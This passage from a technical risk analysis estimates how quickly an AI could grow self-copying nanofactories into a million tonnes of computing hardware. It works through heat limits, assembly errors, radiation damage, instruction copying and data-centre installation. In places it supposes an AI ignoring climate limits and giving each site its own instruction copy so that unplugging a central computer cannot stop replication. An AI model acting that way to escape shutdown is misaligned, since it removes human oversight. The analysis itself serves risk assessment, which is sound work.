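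A film of 30 grams per square metre weighs less than half as much as office paper and, if it were solid diamond, would be about nine thousandths of a millimetre thick. At the end of the reference case it would cover about 21,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Wales, and the factories would have to spread half of it during the last 33 hours. The film would make up almost two-thirds of the million tonnes, leaving 365,000 tonnes of factories (own arithmetic). Wind, rain and land ownership might delay the project more than the energy budget does.

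### Getting heat out of the machine

A factory that dissipates 100 MJ/kg and makes its own mass in 1,000 seconds produces 100 kilowatts of heat per kilogram. Without cooling, its diamond parts would at first warm by about 175 degrees a second, and within several seconds they would reach 600 to 800 °C, the range in which diamond burns in air. Slower copying lowers the heat to 28 kilowatts per kilogram if a copy takes one hour, 2.3 kilowatts if it takes 12 hours and 290 watts if it takes four days (own arithmetic).

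Shape also affects how easily a device sheds heat. A one-kilogram cube of diamond is under seven centimetres on a side and would have to reach about 2,600 °C to radiate 100 kilowatts. Spread into a sheet one thousandth of a millimetre thick, the same kilogram would cover 285 square metres and radiate the same 100 kilowatts at 350 watts per square metre, comparable to the warmth of sunlight (own arithmetic). Tiny separate replicators can therefore keep cool much more easily than a compact factory, as long as they do not crowd together. Phoenix likewise expects the smallest devices in his plan to need little or no active cooling.

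A desktop factory has to bring its parts together to join them, so it needs a coolant. Phoenix's slurry of encapsulated ice absorbs 120 MJ per cubic metre. If making a kilogram of product releases 100 MJ of heat, about 830 litres of slurry must pass through the factory for each kilogram (own arithmetic). In his design, the gaps that carry the coolant take up about two-thirds of the factory's volume. More efficient chemistry would make cooling far easier. Drexler's desktop system, which makes a kilogram an hour, would give off about 800 watts if it dissipated only the 3 MJ/kg he assumed for the mills and their supporting machinery (own arithmetic).

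The coolant only moves the heat out of the factories, so something outside must absorb it. In the reference case with a 12-hour doubling time, the factories give off 1.2 TW during the last doubling. Removing that heat with river water that warms by ten degrees would take a flow of about 28,000 cubic metres per second, more than the Mississippi's. With a four-day doubling time, the flow would be about 3,500 cubic metres per second, a little more than the Rhine's (own arithmetic). Cooling is another reason to spread the factories over many sites or put them by the sea.

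### Freitas's heat limit for the whole Earth

Freitas also calculated how much foraging replicators would heat the planet, and the same heat balance applies to factories that run on fuel or nuclear power. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives:

*P*(machines) + *P*(sun) = 4π*R*² × *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

*R* is the Earth's radius, *T* its mean surface temperature in kelvin and *σ* the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. The emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas sets it at 0.97, the value for soot. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no machines, the equation gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C.

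Once somebody chooses the highest temperature to allow, the equation shows how much heat the machines may release. Dividing the energy needed for the last doubling by that power gives the shortest time the doubling can take:

*t*(last) = *E*(last) / (4π*R*² × *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴ − *P*(sun))

Freitas calculated this for replicators that convert the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The table gives some of his results in everyday units.

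| Mean temperature of the Earth | 0.1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 3½ days |

There is reason to keep replicators that feed on living matter below 373 K, where their food would boil. Wood can catch fire at about 500 K. Freitas's times for the last doubling seem about twice too long, because they match the energy for converting the entire biosphere, although he says that only half of it remains by then (own arithmetic). He also ignores greenhouse gases, which would lengthen the times by making the same heat warm the Earth more. He notes that a more realistic emissivity would lengthen the last doubling by about 40%.

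In Freitas's main example, the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds, dissipate 100 MJ/kg and must keep the Earth at or below 300 K. They reach the heat limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 50 million tonnes, with about 17 doublings left. From then on the total power cannot rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last takes about four months, and Freitas puts the total for all 17 at roughly seven months.

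The reference case stops at a million tonnes, a fiftieth of that mass. Even if its last doubling took only 1,000 seconds, the 50 TW of heat would be about a thousandth of what Freitas's 300 K ceiling allows. If that output continued indefinitely, it would warm the planet by about 0.02 degrees, according to his equation. With a 12-hour doubling time and a ceiling of 285 K, growth could continue to about four billion tonnes, 12 doublings beyond the reference case (own arithmetic). Solar-powered factories could grow further still, since most of the sunlight their collectors absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Planetary heat would therefore not prevent growth to a million tonnes of nanofactories, although it might well prevent growth to a trillion.

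### Replies to Freitas

Freitas found the heat reassuring. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would be easier to notice. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post written soon after the paper appeared, found the slow scenario absurd. It requires replicators to consume the whole biosphere without being noticed, but people would notice the loss of New York regardless of any change in temperature.

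Finney's stronger objection is to the build energy. Drexler's 100 MJ/kg applies to machines whose designers do not care about waste heat, whereas an attacker limited by heat would care a great deal. The figure also makes nanotechnology less efficient than plants. Finney points out that at 10 MJ/kg, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. The criticism is sound because the time at the heat limit is proportional to the build energy, and Freitas had no firm evidence for his value.

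Finney overstates the speed of Drexler's best case when he says it would be over in minutes. He cites a time of 76 seconds from another part of Freitas's paper, but that calculation ignores heat and assumes a one-second copying time. Based on Freitas's table, replicators at 0.1 MJ/kg would take about six hours if the Earth's temperature were limited to 300 K, and about half an hour if it were allowed to reach the boiling point of water (own arithmetic).

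In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) proposed three ways around the limit. Replicators could begin with chemistry that works in warm water and switch to other methods as their surroundings heated up, though he did not expect this to change the result much. They could pump heat away from where they were feeding. Or they could convert a tenth of the biomass and store the rest, which would spread the destruction about ten times faster.

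Pumping heat would reduce local overheating, which can be severe. Freitas estimates that the heat from burning the whole biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01 degrees if it spread evenly through them, but would warm the biomass and replicators by some 5,000 degrees if it stayed in them. Moving heat around the surface does not remove it from the planet, so the global limit would still apply unless the oceans absorbed the heat for a time.

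The option of converting only a tenth matters more, but only to claims about power over people. Replicators meant to kill need not turn everything they destroy into copies of themselves, but an AI building a million tonnes of hardware has to supply the build energy for every kilogram.

Finney and McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough. McCluskey mentions AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as threats that people can see coming and still fail to stop. Heat would make a large project visible. Freitas calculates that replicators spread across the deep-sea floor would become detectable when they released about 2 TW of heat. If they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, they would weigh only 20,000 tonnes at that point. They would then reach a million tonnes in fewer than six more doublings, or about an hour and a half (own arithmetic).

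### How much machinery can run at once

Machines that are put to work keep producing heat after growth ends. In an earlier calculation, Freitas took 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly liberal limit on the heat that people and their machines could release without seriously damaging the climate. He cites speculation by climatologists that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. At a typical power density of 10⁷ watts per cubic metre for working nanorobots, the limit allows about 10¹¹ kilograms (100 million tonnes) of active machinery, not counting machines in storage. That is 10 kilograms each for ten billion people.

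He considered whether engineering could raise the limit. Giant sunshades would devastate plant life and do little to reduce the heat at the surface. Even removing the entire atmosphere would raise the limit only 10 to 20 times. He concluded that the long-run solution is to put the machinery in space.

The million tonnes of the reference case are 1% of Freitas's heat limit, but machinery that releases more heat per kilogram would reach the limit at a smaller mass. Freitas puts molecular arms in continuous operation at about a megawatt per kilogram, so a million tonnes of them would release 10¹⁵ watts, which is the whole limit (own arithmetic). Running them would take about 50 times as much power as the world now uses, so the power supply would probably limit them before heat did. People would set the heat limit to protect the climate and living things, so an AI that cared about neither could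 exceed it.

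## Copying errors and radiation damage

The growth times worked out so far assume that every copy works, but real copies would contain faults. A tool may put an atom in the wrong place during assembly, or radiation may later break a correctly made part. A machine may also pass a corrupted instruction to its copies, which then pass it to theirs. Misplaced atoms and radiation damage mainly reduce the number of working machines, while corrupted instructions can also build up from one generation to the next.

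### Misplaced atoms

Suppose each placement goes wrong with a small probability *ε*, independently of the others. If a machine takes *N* placements to build, the chance that it contains no misplaced atom is

*P*(no error) = e^(−*N* × *ε*)

The two-armed replicator that Freitas described needs at least 70 million placements per copy. With one error per hundred million placements (*ε* = 10⁻⁸), about half of the copies would be perfect. At 10⁻¹⁰, more than 99% would be perfect, and at 10⁻¹⁵, only one copy in 14 million would contain an error (own arithmetic).

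Drexler used both the highest and the lowest of these rates. Freitas and Merkle report that his small assembler in *Nanosystems* could tolerate 10⁻⁸ errors per operation, while he expected 10⁻¹⁵ from mature systems. At 10⁻⁸, about one in six copies of the small assembler would contain a misplaced atom. Yet Freitas and Merkle say that even the earliest systems should copy themselves successfully at least 99% of the time. The small assembler would meet that standard only if no more than about one in 17 misplaced atoms spoiled the machine (own arithmetic).

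Merkle's assembler is less tolerant of errors. Phoenix points out that its controller gets no feedback, so it cannot detect or correct them. A single fault in the 25 million atoms of the assembler's graphite casing could admit contaminants that destroy the work inside. Phoenix concludes that the error rate must be below one in 25 million, and probably close to one in a billion.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Even with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per atom, a one-kilogram factory would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms (own arithmetic), so it must be designed to keep working despite faulty parts.

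### The calculation behind 10⁻¹⁵

Drexler calculated this rate for a stiff arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, working in a vacuum at room temperature. In the example that Freitas and Merkle describe, the arm holds a molecular fragment and makes it react with the chosen end of a double bond between two carbon atoms. Heat makes the tip tremble, and the fragment may react in the wrong place if the tip strays too far. Large displacements are very rare, because their probability falls off roughly as

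*ε* ≈ e^(−*k* × *d*² / 2*k*_B*θ*)

Here *k* is the arm's stiffness, *d* is the displacement that causes an error and *k*_B*θ* is the typical thermal energy. If a displacement of 0.1 nanometres causes an error, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires a stiffness of about 30 newtons per metre (own arithmetic).

Small design changes can therefore change the error rate by many orders of magnitude. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, applied the same reasoning to the sliding rods in Drexler's mechanical computer, for which the target error rate was 10⁻¹². Making the parts twice as big would double their stiffness and bring the rate below 10⁻²⁴. Cooling them with liquid nitrogen would bring it below 10⁻⁴⁰. Merkle concluded that engineers can choose an error rate if they accept lower speed or greater complexity in return.

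An arm 20% less stiff than planned would raise the error rate a thousandfold, from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻¹². Warming the arm from 27 °C to about 100 °C would have the same effect (own arithmetic), which is another reason to keep a fast factory cool.

Trembling is only one source of error. A tool may reach the right spot and cause the wrong reaction, or arrive empty. Impure feedstock alone could cause more errors than trembling, since the acetylene-fed assembler's feedstock is allowed to contain one wrong molecule in 17 billion, about 60,000 times an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ (own arithmetic).

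Nobody has measured the error rate of a machine that builds diamond, because laboratory work is still at the stage of individual reactions. The nearest measured rates come from cells. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand, and cells copy DNA with about one error per billion letters after proofreading and repair. Drexler's figure is a million times lower than the DNA rate. It may be achievable, since a stiff arm in a vacuum works differently from an enzyme in water, but it is a calculated figure and covers only one source of error. Confirming it would take more than 10¹⁵ placements. At a million placements per second, that would take one arm over 30 years, or a thousand arms about 12 days (own arithmetic).

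### How radiation breaks small machines

Rocks, building materials and cosmic rays expose everything on Earth to a little radiation. A fast charged particle ionises the atoms it passes, knocking electrons out of them, which can break chemical bonds. Freitas puts the energy of a gamma ray at about 0.1 picojoules and that of an alpha particle (a helium nucleus thrown out by a decaying atom) at about 1 picojoule. A gamma ray carries as much energy as it takes to break about 180,000 bonds between carbon atoms, and an alpha particle carries ten times as much (own arithmetic).

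In the usual model, a part fails if radiation damages it at all. According to an AccessScience encyclopedia article, breaking a single bond would typically make a molecular machine fail, and the rate of damage is roughly proportional to the machine's mass. Ordinary electronics are now small enough to be vulnerable in a similar way. Wampler, Vizkelethy and Titze (2024) point out in *Statistical analysis of displacement damage in small devices* that the newest transistors are smaller than the cluster of displaced atoms that one neutron from nuclear fission can create. A single rare event may make such a transistor fail, whereas larger ones deteriorated gradually.

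The number of damaging events follows from the radiation dose:

events per kilogram per year = dose per year / energy per event

Natural background radiation delivers about one milligray a year, or 10⁻³ joules per kilogram. Radiation biologists put the energy of a typical ionising event at roughly 60 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so this dose amounts to about 10¹⁴ events per kilogram per year. The table applies that rate to objects of different sizes and adds the assembly errors expected at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ (own arithmetic).

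| Object | Mass | Misplaced atoms when built | Damaging events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator of one billion daltons (about 80 million carbon atoms) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 1 in 12 million copies | one in 6,000 years |
| Phoenix's 200-nanometre block | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 1 in 700,000 blocks | one in 340 years |
| Drexler's mechanical computer | 10⁻¹⁶ kg | 1 in 200,000 computers | one a century |
| Diamond cube, one thousandth of a millimetre on a side | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 1 in 6,000 cubes | one in 3 years |
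| Factory | 1 kg | 50 billion | 3 million a second |

Radiation would almost never hit a microscopic replicator but would constantly hit a factory. The numbers are rough. For a cube one thousandth of a millimetre on a side, Phoenix uses Drexler's estimate of up to a 3% chance of damage a year, about a twelfth of the rate in the table. A fast particle often causes several ionising events as it crosses such a cube, and counting them as one hit would explain much of the difference. Phoenix also notes that nobody yet knows how radiation affects diamond-like nanomachinery.

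People could also expose replicators to far more radiation than the natural background. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Neutrons and nanotech*, Bradbury (2001) proposed using neutron beams to destroy nanomachines in suspect material, much as companies irradiate food. A dose of about 6 gray would cause an average of one damaging event in each billion-dalton replicator, and food irradiation can use thousands of gray (own arithmetic). Bradbury accepts that designers could add redundancy, but it would protect replicators only up to some chosen level of radiation and would make them larger or increase their energy use.

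### Small modules and spare capacity

The two fault rates together limit how large a machine can be if one fault is enough to ruin it. The expected number of faults in a module of mass *m*, built and used over a copying time *t*, is

faults = *m* × (*h* × *t* + *a* × *ε*)

where *h* is the 10¹⁴ hits per kilogram per year and *a* is the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram. To keep the expected number below 1% over a 12-hour copying time, the module can weigh at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms if the assembly error rate is 10⁻¹⁵. That is a diamond cube about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre on a side, roughly the size of a bacterium. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit falls to about 80 nanometres (own arithmetic).

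Below that size, a designer can throw faulty machines away. Freitas and Merkle do this with their acetylene-fed assembler, but acknowledge that the approach fails for larger machines because a radiation hit eventually becomes almost certain. They also say that separate replicators tolerate failures better than a factory does, since the other replicators keep working when one breaks, while a factory has to find the broken module and work around it.

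Phoenix designed his desktop factory to do this with spare modules. At the smallest stages, nine units do the work of eight, so a stage fails only if at least two of its nine units fail. If each unit fails with probability *q*, the probability that the stage fails is about

*q*(stage) = 36 × *q*²

A single fabricator has a 0.024% chance of radiation damage in a year. Including a spare at one stage reduces the probability of failure to about 2 in a million, doing so at a second stage reduces it to about 2 in 10 billion, and at a third to about 1 in 10¹⁸ (own arithmetic). Each later stage without a spare raises the probability about eightfold, because all eight units must work.

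Phoenix calculates that three stages with spares would give the whole factory about a 0.03% chance of failing in a year. But if fabricators failed twice as often as expected, the chance would rise to 7%. He therefore puts spares in four stages. The factory could then withstand ten times the expected rate of damage with a one in 100,000 chance of failure, but it would need about 60% more fabricators.

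The factory would need these spares constantly, because radiation would disable about one fabricator in ten million during each three-hour cycle. Across the factory, that is about 10 billion per cycle, or about a million every second (own arithmetic). The factory would shut down each damaged fabricator and leave the spoiled block in its workspace. A neighbouring fabricator would make a replacement block, or a hollow one that can be made quickly if the product only needs the space filled.

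Spares work less well if one particle destroys several neighbours. An alpha particle leaves a compact trail of damage that could disable a fabricator and the spares beside it. Phoenix assumes that moderate shielding would stop most such particles. Otherwise he would place the spares farther apart, which would complicate the layout and might reduce speed somewhat.

Phoenix expects assembly errors to be rarer than radiation damage, but at Drexler's error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.4 billion atoms per block, they would spoil about 17 times as many blocks as radiation does. If every spoiled block permanently disabled its fabricator, the factory would have about a 10% chance of failing within a year. Discarding the block and continuing to use the fabricator would avoid this, but Phoenix says it would require an extra mechanism. If errors exceeded about one per 40 billion placements, over 3.2% of blocks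 would be faulty, and adding one spare to every eight units would no longer reduce the failure rate from stage to stage (own arithmetic).

### How failures lengthen the doubling time

Suppose a fraction *s* of new copies work, and a fraction *d* of the existing machines break during each copying cycle. The stock is then multiplied by 1 + *s* − *d* every cycle, and the doubling time becomes

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *s* − *d*)

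where *T* is the length of a cycle. The table ignores breakdowns of existing machines and uses a cycle of 12 hours. The last column is for Merkle's assembler, which makes two copies and then destroys itself to release them (own arithmetic).

| Copies that work | Cycles per doubling | Reference case | Cycles per doubling if the parent is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 15 days | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 16 days | 1.18 |
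| 75% | 1.24 | 19 days | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 26 days | no growth |
| 10% | 7.3 | 109 days | the stock dies out |

Failed copies slow growth only moderately as long as the parents survive. If half the copies fail, the reference case takes 26 days instead of 15. Merkle's design would stop growing at that failure rate, as Phoenix points out, because two copies replace each parent and on average only one would work.

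Failed copies still use material and energy. If half the copies fail, each kilogram of working hardware takes two kilograms of feedstock and twice the build energy, unless the factories can recycle the failures. If power or feedstock already limits growth, the later part of the reference case would take about twice as long.

The stock shrinks when machines break faster than working copies replace them (*d* > *s*). With a 12-hour cycle, machines that last a year on average lose only about 0.14% of their number per cycle. But if only one copy in ten works, the machines must last more than ten cycles, or five days, for the stock to grow (own arithmetic). Faster copying also helps against radiation, because each machine takes fewer hits before it has replaced itself.

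### Faults in the instructions

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could make a copy as complex as itself. His machine carries a description of its own design. A constructor reads the description and builds a new machine from it, and then a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it and gives the duplicate to the new machine. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

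Freitas and Merkle contrast this with replicators that inspect their own parts and copy what they find. If such a machine had a bent rod, it would build another bent rod. A machine that follows a description would try to build a straight one, and would succeed if its damaged tools were still accurate enough. Separating instructions from machinery therefore keeps machines from passing on most damage, but an error in the instructions can still pass to every descendant.

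The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that copying errors limit how much information a replicating molecule can preserve. If a description has *L* symbols and each is miscopied with probability *μ*, the fraction of perfect copies is e^(−*μL*). Suppose the perfect version reproduces *σ* times as fast as the faulty ones. It persists only if

*σ* × e^(−*μL*) > 1, which means *L* < ln *σ* / *μ*

The error threshold is the length beyond which copying errors appear in a description faster than selection removes them. If the perfect version reproduces twice as fast as flawed ones and one symbol in 100 million is miscopied, the threshold is about 69 million symbols (own arithmetic).

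*L* is the length of the description, which can be far smaller than the number of atoms. Freitas and Merkle estimate that listing the atoms in a human body would take about 10²⁹ bits, but the inherited instructions contain under 10¹⁰ bits. A nanofactory made of many identical modules could also have a fairly short description.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog essay, applies a similar argument to self-copying space probes. The more information a probe's design contains, the fewer errors per component each generation can tolerate, and the probes would have to stay within that limit for centuries without human help. The equipment that checks for errors also has to be copied, so a fault in it could let other faults through.

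The reference case is much easier because no machine is more than about 30 generations from the seed. Digital instructions are also easy to check. If a machine stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ (own arithmetic). Radiation doesn't seem to be a serious threat to stored instructions either. Phoenix puts the chance of a hit on one word of nanocomputer memory at 9 in 100 million per year. *Evaluating the risk of data loss due to particle radiation damage*, a study of data storage in DNA, exposed dried samples to neutrons and found that particle radiation was not a significant cause of data loss.

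A project could avoid almost all inherited instruction errors by sending every machine its instructions directly from one checked master copy. Suppose each transmission has a 10% chance of introducing an error. If each generation copied its instructions from the one before, only about 4% of copies would still be correct after 30 successive transmissions. Sending them from the master would keep 90% correct in every generation (own arithmetic), and machines with faulty copies could request new ones.

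The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* explains that machines relying on a master copy stop replicating if the link to the central computer breaks or somebody unplugs the computer. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of proposed safety rules for nanotechnology, recommend this arrangement for that reason. A mistake in the master copy would also reach every machine at once. An AI trying to avoid interference might instead give each site its own checked copy, which would still prevent errors from building up through the generations.

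### Faulty machines that keep working

All of these calculations assume that a fault stops a machine or spoils one part. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Nanodebugging*, called this "vastly optimistic". A machine with one atom out of place might keep running and produce slightly wrong parts, which would then damage the rest of the system. He expected error-checking to protect the instructions, but he worried about a mechanical equivalent of prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A defective rod might cause a machine to make more rods with the same defect. He thought the defect would be very hard to find, because he knew of no way to read the positions of atoms inside a complex structure. He concluded that designers must either make machines "fail reliably" or ensure that any fault too small to detect is also harmless.

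*Neutrons and nanotech*, a later post by Yudkowsky (2001), was more optimistic about mature systems. Living things show that molecular machinery can tolerate errors, and he saw no reason why engineers could not design diamond-like parts that survive radiation. He also objected to using the one-hit model to argue that nanotechnology must be fragile. He thought Drexler had chosen this pessimistic assumption to show that the machines were possible, so it could not be used to show what they were unable to do. Yudkowsky still doubted that a human-level intelligence could completely debug a structure of a billion atoms, and he suspected that a hundred trained engineers would have to control the first assembler.

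Bradbury disagreed about why life tolerates damage. He wrote that many biological molecules do not tolerate it, and that cells survive because they have duplicate parts and use energy to recycle damaged ones. About 100 of yeast's roughly 4,000 proteins are devoted to repairing DNA. He was more hopeful about debugging, because the parts Drexler and Merkle had designed contained only thousands of atoms each, and people could check a large machine piece by piece.

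Phoenix proposes that the factory press a plate against each block to check its shape, because a badly shaped block might jam the machinery later. He would leave faults inside the blocks uncorrected and give the finished product enough redundancy to tolerate them. He also expects one misplaced atom to make later placements fail, so many errors would grow until they were obvious. This approach is a good one for structural parts, but it would not catch a fabricator that looks right and builds other machines slightly wrong.

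The harm such fabricators could do depends mainly on how common they are. Suppose every radiation hit in Phoenix's factory left a fabricator running but made all its descendants defective. Each generation would add about three defective fabricators per ten million, and after 30 generations about one in 100,000 would be defective. Assembly errors at 10⁻¹⁵ would raise this to a few in 100,000. But if 1% of new machines acquired an inheritable defect, 14% of the final stock would have one, and the share would rise to 79% if 10% of new machines did (own arithmetic). Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak if error rates are near Drexler's figure, and serious for a crude first design. It would also be stronger if defective machines damaged their neighbours, for example by shedding fragments into shared machinery.

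A defect also spreads further the earlier it appears. One in the seed's first copy would reach half of the final stock, while one that appears in the last doubling would affect a single machine. After ten doublings, the reference case has only 1,024 factories, and every later factory descends from them. A project could pause there to test each one and discard any that built faulty parts, which would add only a week to the growth term.

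## From machinery to usable computing

After thirty doublings, the reference case has a million tonnes of working machinery, but all of it is factories and the equipment that supplies them. To run more copies of itself, an AI needs processors and memory connected to power, cooling and a network. The time it takes to provide these is the last term of the sum, *t*(use).

### What a kilogram of AI hardware contains

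Companies that train and run large AI models buy their computers by the rack, a cabinet up to two and a half metres tall. One current rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. HPE lists its version at 3,300 pounds loaded, with a nominal power of 132 kilowatts and a peak of 155 kilowatts. That is 88 watts per kilogram at nominal power and 104 at peak (own arithmetic). Lenovo lists almost the same power for its version.

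Processors make up little of that weight. Lenovo lists 18 compute trays at 29 kilograms each, nine switch trays at 17 kilograms each and an empty frame at 185 kilograms. The compute trays come to about 35% of HPE's total, and that includes their fans, drives and cooling plates. NVIDIA says its newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 1,296 processor, memory and networking chips. If each were a slab of silicon eight square centimetres in area and 0.8 millimetres thick, together they would weigh about 1.9 kilograms. Hashrate Index, a commercial blog, puts the whole rack at about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms), so the silicon would be roughly a thousandth of the weight (own arithmetic).

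Servers also need cooling and power equipment outside the rack. One of HPE's cooling units serves at most eight racks. A kilogram of server drawing 88 watts needs 2.2 square metres of solar collector in a desert. That collector would weigh 66 grams as a film of 30 grams per square metre, but 22 kilograms at the weight of today's panels. With today's panels, a million tonnes of servers and panels would contain just 43,000 tonnes of servers (own arithmetic).

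Computing per kilogram also depends on how precisely the machine calculates. NVIDIA rates the Vera Rubin rack at 1,260 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 0.7 quadrillion per kilogram (own arithmetic). The rating falls to 288 quadrillion for 16-bit numbers and rises to 3,600 quadrillion for 4-bit numbers if the hardware can skip some of the zeros. Comparing a proposed nanocomputer with today's hardware therefore requires figures for the same kind of operation.

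### Connecting, testing and loading

Delivered chips must be installed before they can be used. The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power in units of the H100, an NVIDIA processor introduced in 2022. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. The range comes from assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, reported that installation took about three months, and late that year it said it had cut this to weeks.

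With a 12-hour doubling time, growth takes 15 days in the reference case, so a three-month installation would take six times as long. Better design can shorten installation. Hashrate Index reports that assembling a Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours, compared with two days for earlier racks. Even so, assembling a million tonnes of these racks (about 550,000) in one day would take 46,000 teams or robots working around the clock (own arithmetic). A nanofactory might deliver a rack as a single finished object, which would remove most of the assembly but none of the testing. Lenovo tests its racks again after assembly, and its engineers adjust the coolant flow on site.

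Some hardware will always be out of service. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2% of an order. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that replacing a part takes down a whole rack, worth about $3 million, until the repair is finished. Newer designs let technicians change some parts while the rest keeps running.

Loading the software should be quick. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver it to a new site in about seven minutes. Inside the site, a Vera Rubin rack's network connections could fill all of its GPU memory in under two seconds at full speed (own arithmetic).

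### When to stop copying

A factory that makes a kilogram of computers makes one kilogram less of new factory. *The industrial explosion* describes two ways to switch replicators from copying themselves to making other machines. They could follow a built-in rule for when to switch, or an AI could send them instructions. A short calculation gives the best time to switch.

Suppose the factories double *n* times from 1 kg and then make only computers. They weigh 2^*n* kilograms and produce their own mass in each copying period. Making 2^30 kilograms of computers, or about a million tonnes, therefore takes another 2^(30−*n*) periods:

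total periods = *n* + 2^(30−*n*)

The table assumes that a kilogram of computer takes as long to make as a kilogram of factory (own arithmetic).

| Doublings before the switch | Mass of factories | Periods spent making computers | Total at 12 hours per period | Total at 4 days per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,024 | 17 months | 11 years |
| 25 | 34,000 tonnes | 32 | 29 days | 228 days |
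| 27 | 134,000 tonnes | 8 | 18 days | 140 days |
| 29 | 537,000 tonnes | 2 | 15.5 days | 124 days |
| 30 | 1.1 million tonnes | 1 | 15.5 days | 124 days |
| 32 | 4.3 million tonnes | 0.25 | 16 days | 129 days |
| 35 | 34 million tonnes | 0.03 | 18 days | 140 days |

The quickest plan takes 31 periods, one more than the reference case. Switching from making factories to making computers five doublings late adds only four periods, while switching nine or ten doublings early adds more than a thousand. If computers took ten times as long to make per kilogram as factories, the best plan would need only about three more periods.

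But a late switch needs far more feedstock and power, because the project builds millions of tonnes of factories that it hardly uses. When supplies are tight, it is better to switch a little early. At a build energy of 100 MJ/kg, making computers takes about 310 gigawatts (GW) after 27 doublings and 1,200 GW after 29. With a 12-hour copying period, the earlier switch adds two days but cuts the power needed by three-quarters (own arithmetic).

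An AI might also want some computers while the factories are still multiplying. If it used a tenth of each period's output for them, the factories would grow 1.9 times per period instead of doubling, and reaching a million tonnes of factories would take 32.4 periods instead of 30. This small delay would bring little benefit early on. After ten days, the project would have about 42 tonnes of computers, the weight of 28 of today's racks (own arithmetic). Diverting output early makes sense only if the new computers are much better than existing ones.

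### Molecular computers, ordinary chips or missing parts

The most ambitious product would be a new kind of computer built from molecular parts. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) projects about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds per logic operation. At that figure, an operation lasting a billionth of a second would lose about 10⁻²⁵ joules to friction, some 40,000 times less than the typical thermal energy at room temperature (own arithmetic).

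Nobody has built such a computer, so a plan that relies on one needs a second unproven technology as well as the nanofactory. Phoenix's factory does have a computer in each production module, so anyone who got it working would already have made simple molecular computers in enormous numbers. But directing a few thousand fabricators is much easier than running a large AI model, which needs huge amounts of memory and very fast connections. The AI would also have to rewrite its software for the new machine and find the faults in both.

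Nanofactories could instead make ordinary chips, whose designs and software already work. If silicon makes up a thousandth of a rack's mass, the chips for a million tonnes of racks weigh about a thousand tonnes. A 1 kg seed would reach that mass in only 20 doublings, or ten days at 12 hours per doubling (own arithmetic). Existing manufacturers would still have to supply the other 999,000 tonnes, and the nanofactories would need reliable reactions for silicon, metals and dopants.

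The least ambitious plan is to buy the chips and make whatever else data centres lack, such as power equipment, cooling systems and memory. A factory that can build only with carbon might be able to make some of this, such as cooling parts, since diamond conducts heat several times better than copper. If all the chips sold by the end of 2025 had been running, the computing in use would have been 25% to 67% higher (own arithmetic). Any further gain would require more chips.

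Better cooling could also free up electricity. Gartner, a research firm, expects data centres to use about 195 terawatt-hours (TWh) for cooling in 2026, as much as for all conventional servers, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* gives 175 TWh for AI servers. If new equipment halved the electricity used for cooling, the saving could power over 50% more AI servers (own arithmetic).

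Memory looks more promising. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a one-kilogram molecular memory that stores moles of bits (a mole is about 6 × 10²³) and might eventually cost between $1 and $1,000 to make. One mole of bits per kilogram would be nearly two trillion times the working memory per kilogram of a Vera Rubin rack (own arithmetic). But an AI also needs to read its memory quickly. A Rubin GPU can perform about 900 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory (own arithmetic), so in many tasks the processor is often idle until data arrives. A vast memory that was slow to read would not reduce that delay.

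### Power for a million tonnes of computers

If the million tonnes were GB300 racks, they would draw about 88 GW and contain 48 million GPUs. If each GPU does the work of two and a half H100s, that is equivalent to roughly 120 million H100s (own arithmetic), or six times all the AI computing sold by the end of 2025.

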